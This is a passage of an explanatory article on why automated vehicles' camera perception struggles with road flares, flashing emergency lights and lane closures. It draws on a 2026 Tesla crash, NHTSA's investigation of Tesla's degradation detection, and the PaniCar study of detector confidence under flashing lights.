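# Why camera-based perception of automated vehicles struggles with road flares, flashing lights and temporary construction

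## What an automated vehicle must do at a flare line or a closed lane

An automated vehicle's camera-based perception turns video into a description of where the lanes run, what is in them and how fast each object is moving. It works well on ordinary roads but has more trouble where police, firefighters or road crews have temporarily changed the road with flares, cones, signs and flashing lights.

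Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a patrol car in closed lanes on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) had closed four lanes with road flares and cones after a fatal crash about an hour earlier. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, the Tesla entered the closed lanes at freeway speed and struck the patrol car, a Dodge Charger with two officers inside. Police1's *Dashcam* notes that the Charger's emergency lights were on. The footage described in KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* shows the Tesla speeding past the flares and cones into the rear of the Charger. Two officers standing behind the Charger ran clear, but the two inside were seriously injured and left hospital the next day.

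The driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was running Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. Three days after the crash, Lambert's *Tesla driver says he was asleep on FSD* (2026) pointed out that the driver's word was the only evidence and that Tesla's logs would show whether FSD was on. A week after the crash, police had not said whether the car had logged any warnings or what technical data they held, according to Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026). News coverage up to 4 December 2026 reported no vehicle data confirming that FSD was on.

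Confirmation could come from federal crash reports, because carmakers in the United States must report crashes in which a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Electrek found that Tesla's report on a different, fatal crash listed the status "Verified Engaged", which means the company had checked its own telematics. Tesla had also redacted the crash narrative, so even a confirmed entry for Fairfield might reveal little about what the cameras picked up. Digital Trends rightly adds that investigators have not established that any visual limitation caused the Fairfield crash. The crash shows what these scenes look like, but so far it is poor evidence of how any particular software handles them.

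### Who has to notice

In a statement quoted by Mint, the CHP called FSD "an SAE Level 2 driver assistance system that requires continuous driver supervision". SAE International, an engineering standards body, rates driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises at all times. Tesla also says on its website that the current features "do not make the vehicle autonomous", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*. A Level 4 automated driving system, such as a robotaxi, drives without human supervision within stated conditions, for example on certain streets and in certain weather.

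The same perception error therefore has different consequences at the two levels. If a Level 2 system misses a closed lane, the driver should brake. A Level 4 system has no such driver, so it must either handle the closure or detect that it cannot and bring the car to a safe stop. Driverless cars also have this problem. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA complained to developers about vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). In November 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways because they had repeatedly driven into work zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

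Human supervision also has gaps. Tesla's main driver monitor is a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to the owner's manual, as cited by Digital Trends, this monitoring will not activate when the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Drivers also become less vigilant as a system handles routine driving smoothly, an effect researchers call automation complacency. This is a particular problem in rare scenes because they usually follow long stretches of uneventful driving.

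### How much road there is

A simple calculation gives a yardstick for any of these systems. At 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) a car with a delay of 1 s between the first usable image and the start of braking travels 30 m before it slows at all. Braking at 6 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, then takes

v² / 2a = 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m,

which makes 105 m in total. If the brakes manage only 4 m/s², as they might on a wet road, the total rises to about 143 m. Recognition at 60 m instead of 105 m leaves 30 m for braking, and the car still reaches the obstacle at about 23 m/s.

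Within that distance, the system has to detect the object, locate it, and interpret it. Each of these steps can fail separately. Darkness or glare may hide a patrol car from the camera. The system may detect the patrol car but place it on the shoulder when it is in the lane. Or it may detect a road flare and locate it to within a metre, but treat it as a harmless bright spot on the asphalt because nothing in the software connects a row of such spots with a closed lane. Interpretation depends on scene context, which is everything around an object that helps identify it and determine what it means for the driver.

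An automated vehicle that recognizes a road flare as a warning also has more distance in which to slow down. If the first flare lies 150 m before the parked car, the vehicle can begin to slow 150 m earlier than one that responds only to the car, so it can brake much more gently.

### One camera frame, from exposure to brake

If the camera takes 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 30 m/s moves one metre between frames. One bad frame therefore matters little, but thirty in a row use up 30 m of road, as much as the 1 s delay.

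To capture a frame, each pixel collects light for a short time, and the electronics convert the result into a number. A control loop sets the exposure time and amplification based on the brightness of earlier frames. On an unlit freeway, these settings have to work for both black asphalt and a burning road flare in the same frame. A pixel that reaches its maximum value records no further detail.

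Next, an object detector, normally a neural network trained on images that people have labelled, draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class from a fixed list and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Software discards boxes that score below a set value, called the detection threshold. Some systems also estimate which parts of the space ahead are occupied, without identifying what occupies them.

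The farther away an object is, the fewer pixels the detector has to work with. If a camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, which gives a view of about 50° on an image 1,920 pixels wide, an object of width *w* at distance *d* covers 2,000 × *w*/*d* pixels. At 105 m, a patrol car 1.9 m wide covers 36 pixels and a 0.7 m cone stands 13 pixels tall. A road flare 30 cm long covers fewer than 6 pixels lengthwise and less than one across, not counting its glow.

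A box gives an object's direction but not its distance, so a vision-only system, which uses cameras without radar or lidar, has to infer distance from cues such as the usual size of a car, the shift of objects between frames, or the point where the tyres meet the road. With the same lens mounted 1.4 m above a flat road, the tyres of a car at 105 m appear about 27 pixels below the horizon. An error of one pixel changes the estimate by some 4 m, and an error of a tenth of a degree in the camera's tilt can change it by 16 m. Depth networks combine many cues and can do better than this one, but they still rely on the same pixels.

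Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's robotaxis use sensor fusion, which combines camera, radar and lidar data into one estimate of the surroundings. Radar and lidar measure distance directly, so fusion makes it easier to locate objects, but the software needs a rule for when data from the sensors conflict.

The tracker predicts where each object from earlier frames should appear, matches the new boxes to these predictions, and corrects each object's position and speed. A tracker commonly waits for several matches before it reports a new object, so that a stray reflection does not trigger the brakes, and it drops an object after several misses. It may therefore never report a parked car that is detected only intermittently.

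A parked vehicle can also come into view late. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, examined an earlier crash in Culver City, California, using data downloaded from the Tesla involved. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla moved right to go around a fire truck parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights on. The Tesla stayed in the lane, accelerated, and struck the truck at about 31 mph. By the measure above, stopping from that speed takes about 30 m.

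Alongside the tracker, other parts of the software mark lane lines, road edges and drivable surface, and many systems compare the result with a stored map. At a new closure, the paint and the map still show the old layout. The prediction software then assigns each tracked object one or more likely paths for the next few seconds. These paths also depend on what the object is and why it is there. A car stopped in an open lane is probably in a queue and will move off, while a patrol car inside a closure will probably stay put.

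Finally, the planner compares candidate paths. It adds up penalties for collisions, broken traffic rules, harsh braking and so on, and passes the path with the lowest total to a controller, which issues the steering and brake commands. Cones usually stand farther apart than a car is wide, so unless an earlier step has joined them into a single barrier, the planner treats the gap between two cones as open road.

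An end-to-end model merges these steps into one network that takes in images and outputs a path or driving commands. Designers train the whole network at once, often to imitate recorded human driving. This avoids losing information between separately built modules, but the network need not produce a list of cones along the way, so an investigator has no detector output to inspect unless the designers have added one. The vehicle must still see, locate and interpret what is ahead, and the 105 m still apply.

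### How to score a detector

Detector results are given as precision, recall and average precision, and an invented example shows how the three relate. A set of test images contains five parked patrol cars. The detector returns six boxes, listed here from the highest confidence score to the lowest. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real car closely enough. Under a common rule, the area shared by the detected box and the true box around the car must be at least half the total area they cover together.

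| Confidence score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.45 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The fifth car gets no box. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the software keeps the top four boxes, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. At a threshold of 0.35, it also keeps a box for one more patrol car and one for another phantom, so recall rises to 0.80 and precision falls to 0.67. Designers cannot keep lowering the threshold, because braking hard for a phantom on a freeway is also dangerous.

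Average precision summarizes the table in one number. It is the sum of the precision values at each correct box, with zero for the car the detector missed, divided by the number of real cars: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5 = 0.68. For a detector with many classes, researchers usually report the mean average precision over the classes.

A vehicle, however, runs at the threshold its designers chose, and a good average precision can hide poor recall at that threshold. A recall of 0.60 is a problem even though the camera delivers many frames, because successive frames show the same parked car in the same darkness behind the same lights, and whatever hid it in one frame is likely to hide it in the next. If misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.4¹⁰, or about one in ten thousand, but the actual chance is likely to be higher.

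### Rare scenes and functional insufficiency

A model's measured precision and recall hold for scenes that resemble the test images. An out-of-distribution scene differs so much from the training data that these measurements no longer apply. The confidence score gives limited protection because it comes from the same training, and a network can give a wrong answer a score of 0.9.

Driving produces many scenes of this kind, which are individually rare but fairly common together. Engineers call them the long tail. Closed lanes are common, but a closed lane at night with burning road flares, a wreck and a patrol car at an odd angle is one combination out of thousands, so failing on it barely changes the score on a general test. If ten of the 10,000 stopped vehicles in a test set are behind road flares, a detector that misses all ten loses 0.1 percentage points of recall.

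An automated vehicle can handle a flare line or a closed lane unsafely even when no part is broken. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers what it calls functional insufficiency, a safety shortfall in what a system can perceive or decide although nothing in it has failed. The shortfall may be in the specification, for instance if nobody wrote down that a row of road flares closes a lane. It may also be in performance, for instance if the specification requires the system to detect a parked car at 105 m and the detector cannot do so at night. More training images may fix the detector but will not by themselves add the missing rule to the specification.

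In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a shortfall into dangerous behaviour. A line of road flares on a dark freeway is plausibly one. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. This includes a driver falling asleep while using a Level 2 system, so the cabin camera belongs in the same safety analysis as the road-facing cameras.

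## What intense and flashing light does to a camera image

A camera pixel is a small patch of silicon in which light frees electrons. The pixel stores these electrons until the end of the exposure, when the electronics measure their charge. A pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, called its full well capacity, and is saturated when it reaches that limit. The electronics also add a small random error to every reading, and a signal weaker than this noise floor can't be distinguished from the error.

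Dynamic range is the ratio between the two limits, usually given in decibels:

dynamic range = 20 · log₁₀(largest signal / noise floor)

A pixel that can hold 10,000 electrons and has a noise floor of 2.5 electrons has a dynamic range of 4,000 to 1, or 72 dB. Every further factor of ten adds 20 dB.

At night, headlamps and street lamps can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near them, a ratio of 100 dB, according to *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024), which simulates driving scenes and the cameras that record them. The paper does not model road flares, but their ratio can be roughly estimated. A typical highway flare gives about 70 candela. If the flame has a visible area of 10 cm², its luminance (the brightness of a surface, in candela per square metre) is 70,000 cd/m². Asphalt at the edge of the headlamps' reach might have a luminance of 0.1 cd/m², which would make the ratio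 700,000, or 117 dB. Asphalt ten times darker would raise it to 137 dB. The LEDs in a police light bar concentrate their light in a smaller area and may produce an even higher ratio.

Manufacturers quote a dynamic range of roughly 120 to 140 dB for automotive sensors. By that figure, a good sensor can barely capture both a road flare and the asphalt beside it, and the figure overstates the usable range. Sensors usually reach it by combining several readings, which causes other problems, and a signal at the noise floor is too weak to show a cone. IEEE 2020, a standard for automotive image quality, therefore bases dynamic range on the contrast-to-noise ratio, as the test-equipment maker Image Engineering explains. This ratio compares the difference between an object and its background with the noise.

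Some of the noise comes from the random arrival of photons. A pixel that collects *N* photons on average varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. Liu and colleagues calculate that small pixels behind an f/4 lens collect only a few dozen photons in 16 ms from the dim parts of a night scene. At 36 photons, the variation is 6, or 17% of the signal, even in a perfect sensor. A detector can average over neighbouring pixels, but this helps less with a distant cone because it covers few pixels.

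### Exposure time

A longer exposure brightens the asphalt and everything else in the frame. A distant road flare covers so few pixels that it hardly changes the average brightness, so automatic exposure control based on that average will expose for the asphalt and let the flare saturate. Once the red, green and blue pixels all reach their maximum, the centre of the flare turns white and loses the colour that would help identify it.

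A light bar close ahead has the opposite effect because it fills more of the frame. The exposure drops, and the signal from the cones around the light bar falls closer to the noise level. Because the exposure loop relies on earlier frames, it can also apply a setting meant for the lit phase of a flashing lamp to the dark phase that follows.

Liu and colleagues compared phone photographs of a night road with simulated images at exposures from 5 to 40 ms. A cyclist in the photographs and a motorcyclist in the simulation both became easier to see as the exposure lengthened. But at 40 ms, glare from the headlamps behind them spread over much of both riders.

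Long exposures also blur a moving scene. If a car travels at 30 m/s and its camera has the 2,000-pixel focal length from the earlier example, the image of a cone 30 m ahead and 3 m to the side shifts by one pixel during a 5 ms exposure and by six pixels during a 30 ms exposure.

### Light that lands in the wrong place

Lens flare occurs when light from a bright lamp reaches pixels where it does not belong. Dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture scatter some of the light, often into streaks around the lamp. Reflections between the glass surfaces send more of it to other parts of the image. When the stray light forms an even haze, engineers call it veiling glare. A dirty windscreen in front of the camera makes the flare worse.

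The reflections can matter because the source is so bright. Modern coatings reflect less than 1% of the light at each surface, and stray light has to reflect at least twice to reach the sensor, which leaves less than 1 part in 10,000. But if the lamp is 100,000 times as bright as the asphalt, the reflection can still be up to ten times as bright as the asphalt in the worst case, when it is as compact as the lamp. Reflections are usually out of focus, so they are weaker but cover a larger area.

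Veiling glare, the haze that scattered light adds to an image, can hide objects even where no pixel saturates. Suppose a pixel records 36 photons from asphalt and 72 from a traffic cone. Photon noise is the square root of the count, so the noise on the asphalt is 6 photons, and the difference of 36 is six times that. If haze adds 144 photons to both, the counts rise to 180 and 216. The difference is still 36, but the noise on the asphalt is now about 13, so the difference is only 2.7 times the noise. Software can subtract the average haze and restore the contrast on the screen, but neither software nor a sensor with a wider dynamic range can subtract the noise that the haze added.

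### Rows and exposures taken at different times

Most automotive cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image row by row. If a sensor with 1,080 rows takes 15 ms to read them all, each row starts about 14 µs after the one above. If each row is exposed for 1 ms, a 1 ms strobe flash brightens a band of about 144 rows and leaves the rest dark. At night the exposures are longer, so most rows record at least part of the flash and the band is wider and softer. A car travelling at 30 m/s also moves 45 cm between the first row and the last, which makes nearby objects look slightly slanted.

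Many cameras extend their dynamic range by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them. A short exposure keeps detail in the road flare and a long one in the asphalt. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a survey of camera weaknesses, notes that these sensors are common in cars and that fast-moving objects can leave motion artefacts because each exposure captures them in a different place.

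The merging step also depends on the lighting staying the same across the exposures. If a pulse of light falls in the long exposure but not the short one, the long exposure may saturate. The software then uses the short exposure, which recorded very little light, and that part of the merged image can be darker than if there had been no pulse.

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this effect by aiming pulsed light at several kinds of camera. One was the comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device, in a stationary car outdoors. In nearly a quarter of its frames, the area around a traffic cone went severely dark. The device's display also stopped showing either a planned path or a blocked one, although the researchers could not trace this to a particular part of the software.

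This is good evidence that the merging step can fail, but weaker evidence about emergency lights. The effect was strongest at short range, in dim surroundings and when the light pointed almost straight at the lens. On a home security camera in the same study, pulses at a regular rate triggered the low-visibility response in all ten trials, while flashing at random rates never did. An ordinary light bar flashes in its own pattern and points in many directions, and Domeke and colleagues did not test one at a road closure.

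### LED flicker

Many LED lamps that look steady switch on and off a hundred or more times a second. The electronics dim them by changing how much of each cycle they are lit, a method called pulse-width modulation. The eye averages the pulses, but a camera's short exposure may fall between two of them. A red signal then looks unlit and its colour is missing from the image, as the self-driving software company TIER IV illustrates in *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*

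The chance of catching the lamp is easy to work out. Let it be lit for a time t_on in every period T, and let the exposure last t_exp and start at a random moment. The exposure catches some light if it starts while the lamp is lit or less than t_exp before the lamp comes on. These starting moments add up to t_on + t_exp in each period, so

P = min(1, (t_on + t_exp) / T).

If a lamp is lit for 1 ms in every 10 ms and the camera's exposure is 1 ms, the probability that a frame catches any of the lamp's light is P = (1 + 1) / 10 = 20%. The lamp looks dark in four frames out of five, and dim in some of the others because they catch only the edge of a pulse.

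A real camera starts its exposures at regular intervals rather than at random, which makes the gaps longer. The lamp above pulses 100 times a second, so a camera running at exactly 30 frames a second samples only three points in the lamp's cycle, 3.3 ms apart. An exposure catches the lamp only if it starts within a particular 2 ms stretch of that cycle, so either one frame in three catches the lamp or none does.

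If the lamp runs slightly fast, at 100.1 pulses a second, the two cases alternate. The lamp appears in every third frame for about 2 s, then disappears for about 1.3 s, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 40 m. A tracker that drops objects after several missed detections could lose the lamp each time it disappears.

Flicker is mostly a problem in bright scenes, where exposures are short. At night, a 16 ms exposure lasts longer than a full cycle of this lamp, so it always catches a pulse. But when the camera merges several exposures into one image, the short exposure can still miss the pulse, and a bright light bar nearby can make the camera shorten the main exposure too.

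This flicker is much faster than the flashing that drivers notice, which is about one or two flashes a second. A lamp that is on for a third of a second and off for a third appears lit for about ten frames and then dark for ten. The camera records this correctly, although the change can still disrupt an object detector. Imatest (2020), which makes image-testing software, says that emergency lights should flash in the image, while brake lights and tail lights should look constant. A filter that smoothed the image over a whole second would remove both the flicker and the flashing that marks a parked vehicle as a patrol car on duty.

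### What the hardware remedies cost

A sensor can avoid gaps between exposures by taking them at the same moment. A split pixel does this with a large photodetector for dim light and a small one for bright light. In the sensor that Liu and colleagues simulated, the small photodetector is 100 times less sensitive than the large one. If it could hold as much charge as the large one, it would add 40 dB of dynamic range at the bright end.

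In the simulated night scene, lens flare saturated the large photodetectors over wide areas. The small photodetectors kept enough contrast in those areas to show a motorcyclist, while the large ones still showed a deer in the dark part of the scene. The simulated scenes were static, so this result does not cover motion or flashing.

The small photodetector takes up space that could be used to collect more light or fit more pixels. *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (2026) gives the example of an earlier sensor with two pixel sizes, which never dominated the market because it lost spatial resolution and was harder to make. Lost resolution matters for a cone that is only 13 pixels tall at 105 m.

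A less sensitive photodetector also helps against LED flicker because it allows a longer exposure. By the formula above, the exposure must last at least T − t_on, or 9 ms in the example, to be sure of capturing the lamp while it is lit. On a sunny day an ordinary pixel may saturate well before that, while one that is 100 times less sensitive will not. The longer exposure increases motion blur, however, and the small photodetector is of little use in the dark.

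Many automotive sensors already mitigate flicker in some way, but *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* describes the methods as often proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily predict how a sensor will handle an unfamiliar light bar. The survey also finds that improving the sensors tends to require changes to the surrounding hardware.

Software can discard an exposure that is inconsistent with the others before merging them. When Domeke and colleagues tried this on simulated night images, the typical brightness error fell from about 60% to 13%. They tested it in their own merging software, not in a commercial camera. Discarding an exposure also loses any detail that only that exposure captured.

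Lamp makers could solve part of the problem by pulsing LEDs faster. At 1,000 pulses a second, a 1 ms exposure always covers a full cycle. *What the Flicker is going on here?* (Miller and Irvin, 2024) recommends much higher frequencies for vehicle lamps that use pulse-width modulation, for people's health and comfort. Cameras would benefit too, but older lamps will stay on the road for years.

*An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) lists the camera and lamp properties that determine flicker in an image. The camera properties are exposure time, sensitivity, full well capacity, readout timing and the method of combining exposures. The lamp properties are frequency, intensity, spectrum, waveform and the share of time the lamp is lit. A camera that records one lamp without flicker may therefore show flicker with another.

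IEEE (2025) addressed this with the IEEE 2020 standard, which sets common tests for image qualities including flare, flicker, dynamic range and noise. *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics* (2022) describes two of the flicker measures. The Flicker Detection Index measures how well a camera separates a flickering lamp from its background, and the Modulation Mitigation Probability measures how well it suppresses the flicker. These tests take time and laboratory equipment, and they assess only the image, so a carmaker still has to find out how its detector responds to that image on a road.

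### Noticing that the image is poor

An object detector can return no boxes for a washed-out patch of an image, just as it can for an empty stretch of road. The vehicle therefore needs a separate check of image quality, which can count saturated pixels and measure contrast, or use a network trained on images of glare, fog and dirt.

The check is most useful if it gives the distance at which the software can recognise an obstacle. By the earlier calculation, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 105 m to stop. If glare means the software can't recognise a parked car until it is 60 m away, the car can travel at no more than about 21.5 m/s (77 km/h, or 48 mph) and still stop in time. A driver-assistance system must slow the car and also alert the driver early enough for them to respond.

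The designers have to choose an alert threshold that balances misses against false alarms, as in an object detector. Suppose dangerous glare occurs in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the check raises a false alarm in one of every 100. Even if it never misses a real case, ten of every eleven alerts will be false, and drivers will soon learn to ignore them.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

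The best public evidence on how such a check performs in traffic comes from a federal investigation of Tesla. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is also reviewing six more recent incidents that may be related.

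Tesla introduced its "degradation detection system" when it began dropping radar in favour of cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's responses of further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

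Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA believes that other crashes may have gone unreported because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them, so the count of nine is a poor basis for estimating how often the system fails.

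Tesla has publicly claimed that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes, as NHTSA noted when it closed the preliminary evaluation. The agency did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which vehicles. If the term means that the network uses raw pixel values instead of a processed image, it could avoid losses from processing. It could not recover detail from a saturated pixel or remove the photon noise of veiling glare, so the claim needs test results to support it.

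On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for such results in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 requests. One is for the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-off between missed conditions and false alarms. The agency asked for the training data, thresholds and error counts of two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for any side effects of changes Tesla made to reduce false braking. It also asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow message is less annoying when it is wrong, but a driver looking elsewhere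 can easily miss it.

The letter also confirms that Tesla has an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system and requested the related messages, test records and safety assessments. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects the request to Tesla's decision to remove radar. The contents aren't public, so outsiders can't tell from the title whether the document reports a test, argues for a design or does something else.

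The public file offers little help because nearly all of its 55 documents were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

The investigation is indirect evidence about a closed lane with road flares. NHTSA's summaries mention glare and airborne obscurants, and the letter mentions glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility includes light sources that keep the system from classifying objects or the path ahead, which could cover a light bar. The definition excludes conditions the vehicle can clear, and a footnote suggests that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. But in a scene with both a road flare and dark asphalt, a shorter exposure recovers detail in the flare and loses it in the asphalt.

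Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. After the Fairfield crash in October, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way. No answer from Tesla or recall from EA26002 had become public by then.

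## How emergency lights make an object detector lose a parked car

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly what emergency lights do to perception. It used the cameras of seven driver-assistance products to film a parked car with its emergency lights off and then on, and ran an object detector on each full recording. Two of the products were Level 2 cars, a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a model from an unnamed "manufacturer C". The other five were dashcams with lane or collision warnings. *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds* (Hope, December 2024) reported on an earlier version of the work, which used only the dashcams and called the effect EpileptiCar.

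The researchers use the name PaniCar for an effect in which a detector's confidence score fluctuates as the lights flash and sometimes drops below the detection threshold. They tested for it in four common open-source detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN), all trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. They used the cameras from the driver-assistance products but not the products' own detection software.

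### Confidence with the lights off and on

For the first test, the researchers put a red and blue light bar on a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 s with the Tesla's front camera. The lights were off for the first 15 s, and the detectors' scores stayed above 0.9. Once the lights came on, the scores of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN swung widely and at times fell below 0.4. Software with a threshold of 0.5 would discard the car in those frames.

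They then filmed a car with a blue lamp for a minute on each of the seven cameras and on a phone. The score again fell below 0.4 at times with the lamp on, although even with the lamp off, the score was steadier on some cameras than on others.

The choice of lamp made a large difference. One of the dashcams filmed seven light patterns from the blue lamp and seven from the red and blue bar. With the bar, 20% of Faster R-CNN's scores were below 0.4, while with the blue lamp the detector scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. Colour probably doesn't explain the gap, because a separate test produced wide swings with blue, yellow and red lights alike. Brightness, beam shape or flash pattern might explain it.

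### Evidence for the cause

In the most striking pair of frames, from the Tesla camera, SSD gave the car a score of 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Feldman and colleagues found that the car's colour distribution differed clearly between the two frames, which they attribute to lens flare from the light bar. Two frames alone can't establish this. The camera may also have changed its exposure in response to the lights, which would alter the colours too.

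The timing of the swings is stronger evidence. The researchers used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, on each detector's confidence score. All four scores showed a peak at about 1.3 Hz (1.3 cycles a second), which was absent with the lamp off. In a laboratory, a photodiode, or light sensor, measured the same 1.3 Hz peak in the lamp's light. Little else in the scene was changing, so the flashes very likely caused the swings. However, this test used the blue lamp, which rarely made Faster R-CNN lose the car completely. The evidence for how deep the swings can go comes mainly from the red and blue bar.

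Lengthening a phone camera's exposure from 1/500 s to 1/30 s widened the swings, as expected if stray light is the problem. Higher amplification narrowed them, and changing the frame rate had no effect.

Darkness made the swings worse. The team filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from 5 m away, once every 15 minutes as daylight faded. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest recording and 0.59 in complete darkness. That would still pass a threshold of 0.5, so a flashing light in the dark doesn't always make a detector lose the car.

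Distance had a less regular effect. The average score was highest at 10 m, within a tested range of 3 to 30 m. At 3 m the lamp saturated much of the image, and at 30 m its flare hid a car that filled only 0.9% of the frame. At both distances, the detector found nothing in the worst frames.

These tests ended well short of the 105 m that a car at 30 m/s needs to stop. At 105 m the lens receives about a twelfth as much light from the lamp as at 30 m, which weakens the flare, but the parked car also covers about a twelfth as many pixels. Someone would have to measure whether the detector does better or worse at that distance.

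### How long the car is lost

Feldman and colleagues added three trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, to Faster R-CNN to see whether they would fill the gaps, and the confidence score dipped just as it had without them. But there is no particular reason to expect a tracker to raise the detector's scores. The planner depends on the tracker to keep the car in its list of objects between detections, and a plot of confidence scores doesn't show whether it did.

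Suppose a lamp flashes 1.3 times a second and the detector's score for a parked car is below the detection threshold for 40% of each cycle. A cycle lasts 1 / 1.3 = 0.77 s, so the detector loses the car for 0.31 s and detects it for the remaining 0.46 s. An approaching vehicle at 30 m/s travels about 9 m during each gap. If its camera takes 30 frames a second, the car is missed for about 9 frames and detected for about 14.

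If the system is already tracking the car, the gap in detections may do no harm. A tracker that keeps an unmatched object for 30 frames will keep the car through every gap, and the predicted position will stay close to the real one because the car isn't moving. But a tracker that deletes an object after five missed detections will lose the car in every cycle.

Starting a track is harder. Suppose the tracker needs three matches in a row before it reports an object. In steady light that takes 3 frames, but if the car comes into range just as a gap begins, it takes 12, and the vehicle has travelled 9 m farther. If the car first became detectable at 105 m, the vehicle had no distance to spare. It now runs out of road with 9 m of braking still to do and hits the car at

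√(2 × 6 × 9) ≈ 10.4 m/s,

or 23 mph. If the car was detectable from 150 m, the same gap leaves plenty of room to stop.

To avoid braking for phantoms, the rule that triggers hard braking might require 15 detections in a row. In this example it would never trigger, because the car is detected for only about 14 frames at a time. A rule that requires any 12 detections in the last 24 frames would trigger within 21 frames, even if the car came into range at the start of a gap. Designers can solve part of the problem this way without improving the detector, although a rule that tolerates gaps also lets more phantoms trigger braking.

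### Removing the flare

Another approach is to clean the image before it reaches the detector. Feldman and colleagues tried four neural-network methods for removing lens flare on frames from YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. The methods didn't help much. Faster R-CNN's average confidence fell from 0.63 on the original frames to 0.59 with the best of the four methods, while that of YOLOv3, an older version of YOLO, rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

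Three of the methods were also too slow. A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms to process each frame. On a desktop graphics card, these three needed about 70 ms or more before detection began. The fourth, HTNN, took 19 ms.

Earlier flare-removal research dealt mainly with steady sources such as street lamps and used image quality to measure success. An image can look cleaner without containing any new information that a detector can use. Newer methods may improve detection. *DFDNet* (2025) reports that flare removal clearly improved night-time detection by YOLOv11, and *FlareX* (2025) shows bicycles and motorcycles that a detector found only after the flare was removed. Both papers support these findings with example images, which can't show whether a detection stays steady while a light flashes. *DFDNet* also lists model size and the computation required as obstacles to using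 such methods on small devices.

### Caracetamol

Feldman and colleagues' remedy is called Caracetamol, a blend of "car" and "paracetamol". It processes each frame twice. The original detector receives the original frame, so the system keeps every detection it would have made anyway. A network called the denoiser removes the flare from a copy of the frame, which then goes to a second detector that has had extra training on scenes with emergency lights. Caracetamol then combines the two sets of boxes.

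Driving datasets contain few night images of emergency vehicles with their lights on. For the extra training, the researchers added artificial red or blue lights to about 27,500 night images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images from Berkeley. The denoiser came from a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to convert one kind of image into another without matched examples. One network learned to add emergency lights to a scene and the other to remove them, using about 1,000 images of each kind.

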